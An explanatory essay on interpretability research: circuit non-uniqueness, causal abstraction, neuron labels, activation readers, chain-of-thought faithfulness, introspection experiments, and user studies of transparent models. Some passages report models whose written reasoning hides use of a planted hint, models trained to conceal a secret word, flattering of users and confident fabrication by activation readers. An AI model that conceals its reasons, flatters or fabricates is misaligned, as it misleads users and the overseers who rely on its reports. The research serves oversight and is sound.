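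Larger networks had more explanations. As the researchers widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when they looked for circuits first, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way of matching an algorithm to neurons. The true numbers of interpreted circuits are higher, because in these larger experiments the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

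When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logical functions at once, they found fewer explanations with each added function up to four, and no clear change beyond that. Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from about 52 to 29 but raised the number of interpretations per circuit from about 2,300 to 16,400. Training until the error was extremely low reduced the number of algorithms only modestly.

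They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not list all its circuits, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 that worked. If there is any working circuit in the earlier layers, the whole network has at least that many.

### What the explanations disagree about

The explanations conflict less than these numbers suggest. In one of the XOR networks, four algorithms passed. One computes "at least one is on" and "not both are on", and outputs 1 if both statements are true. Another computes "neither is on" and "both are on", and outputs 1 if both statements are false. Méloux and colleagues matched these two algorithms to the same neurons, and the only difference is which activations count as true. The other two algorithms also differ only by such a swap, and each includes a redundant step.

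Some of the disagreement between interpretations comes from treating every neuron as either on or off. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit. It contains a neuron whose activation is highest when both inputs are off, lower when one is on, and lowest when both are on. Twelve of the interpretations use a low threshold, so the neuron counts as on unless both inputs are on. The other twelve use a high threshold, so it counts as on only when both inputs are off. Someone who reported the three levels instead would not have to choose a threshold, and could set the neuron to each level in turn to find out which differences affect the output.

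The number of circuits is inflated too, because a circuit counts as perfect even if it includes connections that make no difference. Five such connections turn one circuit into 32 perfect ones, since each can be included or left out.

Some real disagreements remain. For example, the algorithms that passed can place "at least one is on" in either of two neurons. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring simpler explanations would settle such cases, because it seems arbitrary to reject an explanation for using one more neuron than its rival.

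### Matching any algorithm to any network

Méloux and colleagues assumed that an algorithm's intermediate values are in particular neurons or groups of neurons. The values could also be spread across a layer in some other way, so researchers often convert the layer's activations into a new list of numbers before looking for the values. They then swap some of these numbers and convert the result back into activations. If the swaps have the same effects as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

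Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is worthless if researchers may use any reversible recoding they like. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs the task, with an IIA of 1, under these conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
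- Every output is possible from every layer, given the right activations.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit in the right order.

Roughly, if a layer keeps all the information about the input, a complicated enough recoding can compute the algorithm's answer and then pick activations that make the network produce it. The middle layer of the nine-number network does not keep all that information, because when only one input is on, the layer's activations are the same whichever input it is.

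Secret codes have the same problem. Suppose each letter of a message can move along the alphabet by a different amount. CAT becomes DOG if its letters move by 1, 14 and 13 places, but any other three-letter word could also become DOG with different amounts, so someone who reads DOG can't tell which word was sent. But if every letter has to move by the same amount, there are only 26 possible readings, and if one reading of a long message is good English, it is almost certainly right.

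Sutter and colleagues showed that suitable recodings can be found in practice. They used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their algorithm checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible enough recoding, it perfectly matched models with random parameters, even though these models can't do the task. This raises the same concern as the dead salmon argument, but about a test based on interventions.

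### What makes a match informative

One remedy is to allow only linear recodings, which can rotate a layer's activations but not bend them. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear recodings came close to a perfect match only after full training, and the match improved roughly as the model learned the task. This is much closer to what we would expect from a test that detects something the model has learned. But linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may be doing part of the task themselves.

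There is also no general argument that networks store everything linearly. Some small networks do not, and a linear recoding would miss what they have learned. A rule that allowed researchers to search only groups of neurons would also be too strict. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, for example whether both pairs consist of identical objects. An obvious algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Researchers could not find the intermediate results in any group of neurons, but they found them after rotating the activations.

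Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who restrict recodings too much may miss real mechanisms, but if they allow any recoding they will always find what they are looking for. They know of no principled way to balance how well a recoding works against how complicated it is. But one of their experiments suggests that trying a recoding on new examples is a better test. A recoding fitted to sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with different names. Similarly, someone who invents a separate shift for each letter of one message can't use those shifts to read the next.

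Geiger and colleagues think that prediction distinguishes a good explanation. They compare the theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, ordinary physical objects carry out almost any computation. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even if only a contrived recoding shows it. But they deny that this explains much, because people rarely want to understand only the cases they have already seen.

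For instance, a child might correctly compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, they should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail with arrows, the explanation was wrong or too general. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that explanations of language models can also predict behaviour in new cases. Researchers who had used linear recodings to locate a model's intermediate values could predict how well the model would perform on variants of a task for which other prediction methods failed.

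Testing accounts on new cases gives a reason to prefer some over others, but more than one may remain. Two accounts might predict the same answers for new names but different answers for sentences in another language. So researchers have to decide how far the new cases should differ from the old ones.

### Descriptions at different levels

Perhaps it is a mistake to expect a single account. Williams and colleagues criticise the assumption that there is "One True Decomposition", a uniquely correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these levels is the only real one. Someone studying a circuit of neurons in the brain can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event, but someone else can ask how the neuron fires, and the answer involves channels in its membrane that open and close.

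Explanatory pluralism is the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing, each suited to a different purpose. Williams and colleagues apply this view to sparse autoencoders. When researchers allow an autoencoder more candidate features, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. A feature for fruit and separate features for apples and pears could both be useful, depending on whether someone wants to control a model's answers, understand how it handles new cases or detect deception. People who expect a single true list of features see this splitting as a problem.

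Pluralism explains how accounts of a model that differ in purpose or level of description can both be correct. It does not fully answer Méloux and colleagues, who kept the purpose and level the same to rule out such compatible accounts. If one account places a step in a particular neuron and another gives that neuron a different role, pointing out that a system can be described at several levels does not resolve the disagreement.

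Another reply is that an explanation only has to help people predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and note that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. An engineer doesn't need to decide which one is correct. For a network, however, the existence of other explanations can matter in practice. In an early study of a language model, researchers found that when they switched off the parts that normally did a job, other parts took over. Someone who knew only the usual circuit, and switched it off to stop the model from doing that job, would have failed.

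### Several circuits in language models

Méloux and colleagues' results might not apply to language models, which are very different from networks with a dozen neurons. The researchers reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. Two studies from 2026 found that it persists, although it looks less serious.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested models on two-step questions. One, about *The Lion King*, requires identifying Simba to reach the right answer, Scar. Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", which made the model prefer "Simba". Across three small language models, the same procedure made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while changing 12 random neurons never did.

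Twelve neurons have only 4,096 possible subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. Changing the model's preference rarely required all 12 neurons, and in one model four were enough for "Simba". In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident of the right answer, but in only 4 of the other 13. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs further testing.

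If two separate groups of components can each change a model's answer, that is a fact about the model, just as a door may open with either of two keys. The accounts describing each group conflict only if someone claims that one group is the only mechanism.

Yavuz also found that a stricter test can expose a poor explanation. In another experiment, on capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, which suggested that they held the answer. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries made almost no difference, so there was no evidence that they held anything specific to the question.

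Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied whole circuits. They gave a copying task to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should continue with D. They ran an automatic circuit-finding method 15 times on each model, sometimes with common tokens and sometimes with rare ones. The 75 circuits differed, and those for rare tokens were larger, as if the models had a special mechanism for rare tokens.

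The researchers then tested each circuit on the other kinds of token. Connections that appeared only in the circuits for one kind generally helped with the others too. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough to achieve at least 99% of the performance. Activations from common and rare tokens were also interchangeable. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the differences came from the method, which must select among connections that have much the same effect.

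Their tests might have been unable to detect different mechanisms. To check, they trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue, and confirmed that six of these models used different parts for each rule. The tests found a difference in those models, but they could still have missed very small differences in the Pythia models, or differences inside the components that the circuits connect.

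How researchers carry out an analysis also affects the explanation they get. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices that researchers could reasonably make either way, and concludes that evidence from circuits is not robust to changes in them. This would be a serious problem if a company had to file an explanation with a regulator, because the company could make whichever choices gave the most convenient explanation.

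### Telling whether two networks work the same way

We may be able to tell whether two networks work in the same way even if there are many ways to describe how each one works, just as we can tell whether two rooms are equally long by measuring both in feet or both in metres. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements either one also implements the other. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions under which the similarity of networks' activations shows that their interpretations are equivalent.

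Their test compares two networks without requiring anyone to know the interpretation of either. Researchers make variants of one network by changing parts that do not matter for the task, so the variants should still work the same way. They then compare the original's activations with those of the variants and the second network. If the second network is as similar to the original as the variants are, the two networks probably work alike and get a score near 1. If the variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

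Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network decided whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing their answers could not have separated them this clearly.

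They then applied the test to the task of choosing the right name, as in the sentence about Juana and Kristi. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models do this with one circuit and Pythia models with another. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them.

These results restore a kind of uniqueness, but only relative to a chosen level of description, since all six algorithms do the same thing at a very general level. The results also depend on correctly identifying which parts do not matter. *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, lists assumptions that researchers make when they copy activations from one run to another, such as that the parts they study include every route that could produce the effect, and that the copying does not activate a normally idle route. The paper argues that researchers should state such assumptions,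 which they rarely do. They can check the assumptions exhaustively in a tiny network, but usually have to take some on trust in a large one.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an algorithm and a network can agree under every corresponding intervention without this showing where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate these variables, researchers also have to assign each one a separate group of the network's variables.

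### No fact of the matter, or weak tests

Quine thought that two translations could agree with all the facts and still conflict. It is harder for accounts of how a network computes its answers to conflict in this way, because the parameters determine what the network will do for every input and after every possible change to it. If two accounts disagree about any of these cases, someone can test the case to find out which is wrong. Accounts that agree about every case agree about what the network does, and may be the same account in different notation, like the algorithms that differ only in which activations count as true.

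So when conflicting accounts of a network's computation all pass, the usual reason is that the tests were too weak. Even an IIA of 1 covers only the swaps specified in the candidate algorithm. Researchers could also switch off neurons that aren't part of the algorithm, or set a neuron to an intermediate level. They can't try every change to a large model, so they may never find out which of two accounts is right, but that wouldn't show that neither is right.

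Quine's conclusion is more plausible for claims about what a network's activations *mean*. Two people can agree about every activation and every intervention, yet disagree about whether a neuron represents rabbits or parts of rabbits. As with the unit h2 in the nine-number network, nothing inside the network would settle the disagreement. Its training or purpose might, but someone who agrees with Quine will expect some choices to remain open even then. Quine held that this is also true of English speakers who talk to one another, so it is not a special reason to doubt that people can know how a network works.

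## Can explanations in words show what happens inside a model?

Researchers usually describe what they find in a network in words, and language models now write many of these descriptions. The models label neurons, translate activations into sentences and describe their own reasoning. Using them adds another layer of mediation between people and the network, which is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands.

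An explanation of a model's activations is evidence that they contain certain information only if the explanation would have been less likely had that information been absent. Suppose a language model receives some activations and writes "the text is about Paris". It may have read this from the activations or guessed it. Researchers can check in three ways. They can use a case where they already know the answer, perhaps because they planted it. They can ask a control model that has the same general knowledge but not the activations. Or they can intervene, for example by substituting activations from a text about Rome, and see whether the sentence changes to match.

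### Labels for single units

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They covered all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL in three steps:

1. GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron, together with the activation for each token, and wrote a label.
2. Using only the label, a language model predicted the neuron's activation for each token in other passages.
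3. The researchers scored the label by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

Just over 1,000 neurons received labels that scored at least 0.8. A low score is hard to interpret, because the neuron may have no simple function, or it may have one that GPT-4 missed.

An explanation can also score well while leaving out something that affects a unit's activation. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) describes a unit labelled as responding specifically to the token "How". In three of the example passages, "How" comes straight after "Q:" and the unit's activation is about 4.3. In three others, "How" appears elsewhere and the activation is between 2.0 and 3.2. Suppose someone tests the label on these six passages and on six without the word, where the activation is zero. Predicting "on" for every "How"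 and "off" for everything else gives a correlation of 0.94 with the real activations, even though the label doesn't mention the effect of "Q:". A test using only passages that contain "How" would reveal the omission, because the label predicts the same activation for all of them.

A high score therefore shows that a label helps people predict when a unit is active in texts like those in the test. It isn't evidence of learning, as Heap and colleagues showed with random networks, and it doesn't show that the model uses the unit for what the label describes. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's labels by intervention. Even the labels given with the most confidence had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts in their labels.

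### Readers trained on activations

A label describes one unit, but researchers often want to know what a whole pattern of activations represents. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, in which one language model, the reader, is trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To make a training example, researchers might instruct the model they are studying to talk like a pirate, then record its activations during a conversation. They ask the reader, "What is the assistant's tone?", and they know the answer because they wrote the instruction. The reader usually starts as a copy of the model being studied, and training adjusts it until it can answer from the activations without the text of the conversation.

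Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a wider range of tasks, with about a million examples. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was favourable. In others, the reader had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it had received. The reader's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded activation, v, to the reader's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

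h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula scales v to the same length as h, so readers can handle activations from different layers without further adjustment.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the readers on secrets that researchers had planted. Twenty models had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without writing it. The reader named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. Other models had learned invented biographies. When one of these models processed only a person's name, the reader had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. For openly available models, it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for a reader without the special training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, it was right 35% of the time. The facts were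 not in the prompt, and the reader had never been given the biographies. But its answers were usually wrong and rarely expressed doubt, because nobody had trained it to express uncertainty.

### Answers that do not come from the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares readers with a control, a language model that saw the original text but no activations. The questions came from earlier researchers' tests of readers and included, for example, which currency a country uses. With Llama 3, the LatentQA reader and the control both averaged 64%. With Ministral, the control averaged 68% and the LatentQA reader 61%. The LatentQA reader might have recovered only the country's name from the activations and supplied the currency from its own knowledge.

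Researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations. A second model, given only this reconstruction, answered most kinds of question about as well as the LatentQA reader. A reader may therefore be recovering the input text and answering from that, a problem called text inversion. The recovered text is real information from the activations, but people already had it.

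To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues also trained models on invented people. The reader gave the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted what one might guess from a person's name, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. They then used invented names with invented foods, sports and countries, and varied which model had learned the facts.

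| Did the model being read know the facts? | Did the reader know them? | Right answers, across six kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 15–33% |
| No | Yes | 12–45% |

In the last row, the activations could not have contained the facts, yet the reader did about as well as when they could. Lucky guesses may account for some of this, since the reader's training data had at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact. But if the reader had been getting the facts from the other model's activations, it should have done much worse in the last row than in the one above.

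This result doesn't apply to every reader. The readers that Karvonen and colleagues trained had never seen the biographies, so their above-chance accuracy must have come from the activations. In less controlled tests, it is harder to tell where correct answers come from. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the readers' answers were often too vague to be wrong, that they confidently made things up when asked for details, and that text inversion explained many apparent successes.

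Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems with better questions. A language model split a piece of written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the earlier part but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the score on their set of tests rose from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The readers still often made things up. Asking several times helped to catch this, though it cannot catch a mistake that a reader makes every time. On the secret-word task, a reader was right 47% of the time. When the researchers kept only answers on which at least eight out of ten attempts agreed, 94% were right, but they discarded about four-fifths of the cases.

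A reader can also detect something that its answers don't show. When asked whether a model was flattering its user, one reader was right only half the time because it tended to answer "No" to everything. Yet it gave "Yes" a higher probability when the model was flattering the user. Ranking by that probability would have placed a case of flattery above a case without it 83% of the time. A faulty tool can look the same as a tool with nothing to find. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports that its researchers could not reproduce LatentQA from the released code and trained reader. They left out the LatentQA results because a broken reader would have looked like evidence for the conclusion they wanted.

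### Explanations that people can turn back into activations

Questions give a reader something to guess from. If researchers ask whether a model thinks its user is Russian, "yes" is a tempting answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by asking no specific question. One model describes an activation in a few short paragraphs. A second model sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two learn together to minimise the difference between the original, h, and the reconstruction, ĥ. The method works much like a sparse autoencoder, but with a paragraph in place of the list of features. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

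FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. Their models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The two models might have developed a private code that looks like English. The researchers checked for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the useful information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

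A false description can still help with reconstruction. For a text about Korea's Joseon dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions, but the name would still point the second model towards Korean history. When the researchers deleted single claims, reconstruction worsened most when the claim was true, but false claims related to the text also helped more than unrelated ones. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

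People can catch such mistakes by looking at the text, but they can't check a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects a trick this way. The training is also a reason for caution, because the first model initially learned from summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers had asked to imagine what a language model reading each text must be "thinking about". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of the talk of thoughts and plans may therefore come from Opus 4.5's idea of a language model.

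Interventions give better support for some of these claims. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of this line mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt one activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference between them to the model's own activation. In about half of the attempts, the model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead.

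The edit may simply have pushed the model towards the word "mouse", but that objection is harder to make about another experiment. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and made the corresponding change to the activation. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random change. Neither word is a number, so the edit seems to have changed something that the model used to choose its answer. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt.

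### What written reasoning leaves out

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text helps cause the answer, because each new token depends on the earlier ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests of how much the reasoning matters, in which researchers cut it short, insert mistakes or paraphrase it. If deleting half of the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the answer probably didn't depend on that half.

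In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model's written reasoning leaves out causes of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned using the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left the hint out, so the omissions were not simply due to brevity.

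Most explanations can't be checked against a known answer, but these can, because each question was asked with and without the hint. If the model switched its answer when the hint was added, the hint probably caused the switch. The experiment shows that the reasoning was incomplete, but parts of it may still be true. For example, a model may work through a calculation and then use the hint to choose between two close options.

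Researchers can also look for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) does this by checking for contradictions. If a model argues that one river is longer than another, then argues that it is shorter when someone reverses the question, at least one argument probably supports an answer the model would have given anyway. Models trained to reason did better on such tests but were not entirely faithful.

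### People's reports of their own reasons

People also leave out causes when they explain their choices. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, almost everyone denied it. Language models can behave similarly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the right answer to every multiple-choice example in the prompt came first. The models then tended to choose the first answer.

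Nisbett and Wilson also used a kind of control reader. They described some of their experiments to people who had not taken part and asked what would have influenced the participants. These outsiders gave much the same answers as the participants had given about themselves. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had relied on common beliefs about what influences people rather than observing the causes of their own behaviour. When such beliefs are right, a person's report is accurate, but it still isn't evidence that the person observed those causes.

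The same control can help test whether language models have privileged access to their own workings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites evidence that they do, because models trained to predict their own behaviour do better than other models trained to predict it. But when researchers tested models' judgements about language, this advantage came largely from similarity, since a model that closely resembled another could describe it nearly as well as the other could describe itself.

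Nisbett and Wilson doubted people's reports about why they had done something, but did not deny that people know things about themselves that others don't, such as what they are attending to or what they plan to do. A language model might likewise give unreliable accounts of its reasons even if it can report some of its current internal states.

### Reports of injected states

Language models are trained on many human accounts of introspection, so they can produce convincing ones without examining their own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore tested whether Claude models could report states that had been planted in them. Lindsey told the models that researchers might inject a "thought" and asked whether they detected one. On some trials, Lindsey added a pattern of activations for a concept such as "dust". At the best settings,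 Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of these trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It would change if the state changed.
- The model did not work it out by reading its own earlier output.
- The model has registered the state *as* a state of its own, and is not just turning it into words.

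The last condition is there because an injection can produce the right word without any self-knowledge. If a model is stimulated so that it tends to write "love", it may answer a question about what it is thinking with "I am thinking about" and then write "love". Lindsey therefore first asked whether there was an injected thought. The pattern for "dust" gives a model no obvious reason to say yes to that question. The same patterns did not make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions. Lindsey counts this as indirect evidence for the last condition, not proof.

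Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 54% of coherent trials, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. About three-quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". At one setting where it seemed to detect injections well, it also claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands. Injection therefore made it more likely to agree to strange suggestions, though it agreed more often that it had received an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something unusual and then make up what it was.

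Models do better when they choose from a list. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while the model processed the first part of a conversation, then stopped the injection before asking about it. The transcript was the same with or without the injection, so the model could not get the answer from the text. When it had to pick one of nine concepts, its responses carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the right one, out of a maximum of about 3.2. Guessing would have given zero. Some of the content was available to the model, even if it could seldom name a concept unaided.

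In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made guessing easier to measure. They injected a concept at one of ten tokens, or nowhere, and asked the model which token they had changed. Three models chose the right token in 44% to 66% of trials on average, compared with 10% by chance. The researchers had picked concepts that the models were good at locating, so these figures are probably higher than for concepts in general. Random patterns of the same size did not produce the effect.

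Zou and colleagues also intervened on the mechanism behind the reports. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When the researchers redirected one or two of these heads to a different token, the models most often reported that token, although the injection had not moved. The reports therefore depended on an internal signal that could be wrong.

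*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers injected patterns representing pain into a model. The patterns changed the model's behaviour, researchers could still detect them at the point where the model formed its answer, and the model could be trained to name them without error. Without that training, it reported pain no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Asking the untrained model would therefore have given almost no evidence that the patterns were there.

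## Does seeing inside help people predict, correct or audit a model?

If seeing inside a system gives people an understanding of it, those who can see inside should do better at tasks that require that understanding, such as predicting what the system will do, repairing it or finding behaviour that someone has hidden in it. Researchers can therefore use such tasks to test Ananny and Crawford's point that people may see inside a system without knowing how it works.

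### A chip with every part visible

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether the methods of neuroscience would reveal how a processor works, using one that engineers already understand. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Others had photographed it through microscopes, mapped the connections among its 3,510 main transistors (electronic switches) and written a simulation accurate enough to run old video games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record every transistor's state at every moment and could change any transistor's state.

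In one experiment, researchers forced each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checked whether the system could still draw the first frame of each of three games. For 1,565 transistors this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. For 186 it stopped only one game, even though each transistor does a small part of some general job, such as adding two numbers. If Donkey Kong needs a particular addition before its first frame and the other games don't, a transistor involved in that addition will seem specific to Donkey Kong.

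The other methods also found patterns that were real but told the researchers little about how the chip computes.

| What the researchers did | What they found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped transistors by their connections | Several types of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors seemed tuned to brightness | The transistors shown as examples have no direct connection with brightness |
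| Averaged the activity in each region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Used one region's past activity to predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers (small stores for numbers) | The accumulator does influence the registers |
| Reduced all the activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both signals exist, but they explain little of how the chip processes information |

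Engineers, by contrast, say that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and then fetches the next one. An adder carries out instructions to add two numbers. It consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Engineers can point to each module and say how its output depends on its inputs, and many engineering students know several ways to build a module that does the same job.

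This counts as understanding because it lets engineers explain the chip, predict what it will do in new cases and say how changes would affect it. An engineer who knows that a transistor helps carry the one in an addition can work out which programs will fail without it, including programs that nobody has run. A list of the transistors whose removal stops Donkey Kong doesn't allow this. The simulation doesn't either, because a person can use it to predict the chip's behaviour without knowing what an adder is.

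Jonas and Kording leave open the possibility of discovering how the chip works by studying it. They think their experiments would have revealed more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, instead of starting whole games. Someone who already knew that processors contain adders could also have searched for one. Researchers who study neural networks can often do both, by choosing inputs that isolate one computation and testing a proposed algorithm. But engineers designed the chip in modules, and a trained network may not divide up so neatly.

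### House prices with the model in view

The people who studied the chip were experts with too much to look at. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave ordinary people a model they could read in full. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment. Everyone saw all eight facts, and every version gave the same rounded prediction for ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed.

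The first experiment had 1,250 participants, with about 250 in each of these four groups and 252 who had no model. Participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-fact model's weights were clearly the best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights did worse than even the people who saw none. Seeing the weights therefore helped people guess the model's predictions only when there were few weights to take in.

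Seeing the model's two weights did not help participants use it. For ordinary apartments, participants' own estimates were less accurate than the model's, so they would have done better to copy it. But those who saw the two weights followed the model no more closely than those given an eight-fact model with its workings hidden.

The researchers also included apartments that the model prices badly. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment with three. Participants who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than those who could not. For a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, participants without a model came closer to the selling price than those who had one.

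A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the odd number of bathrooms, so in the fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights made no significant difference to people who got this warning, but it again made the others do worse.

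Another possible cause was that people who could guess the model's high prediction already had a high number in mind when they made their own estimate. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the loss remained when the researchers dropped the guessing step from the fourth experiment.

The researchers themselves had used the model's weight on bathrooms to work out what kind of apartment it would overprice, and then invented some examples. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Participants who saw the weights had the same information, but they were trying to price an apartment rather than find where the model would fail.

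These participants were not experts, and the model was very simple. Results also depend on the task. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (2020), people tried to tell which black-box models were more accurate. The number of features had no detectable effect on how well they did, although the simplest explanation method worked best.

### Transparent to whom?

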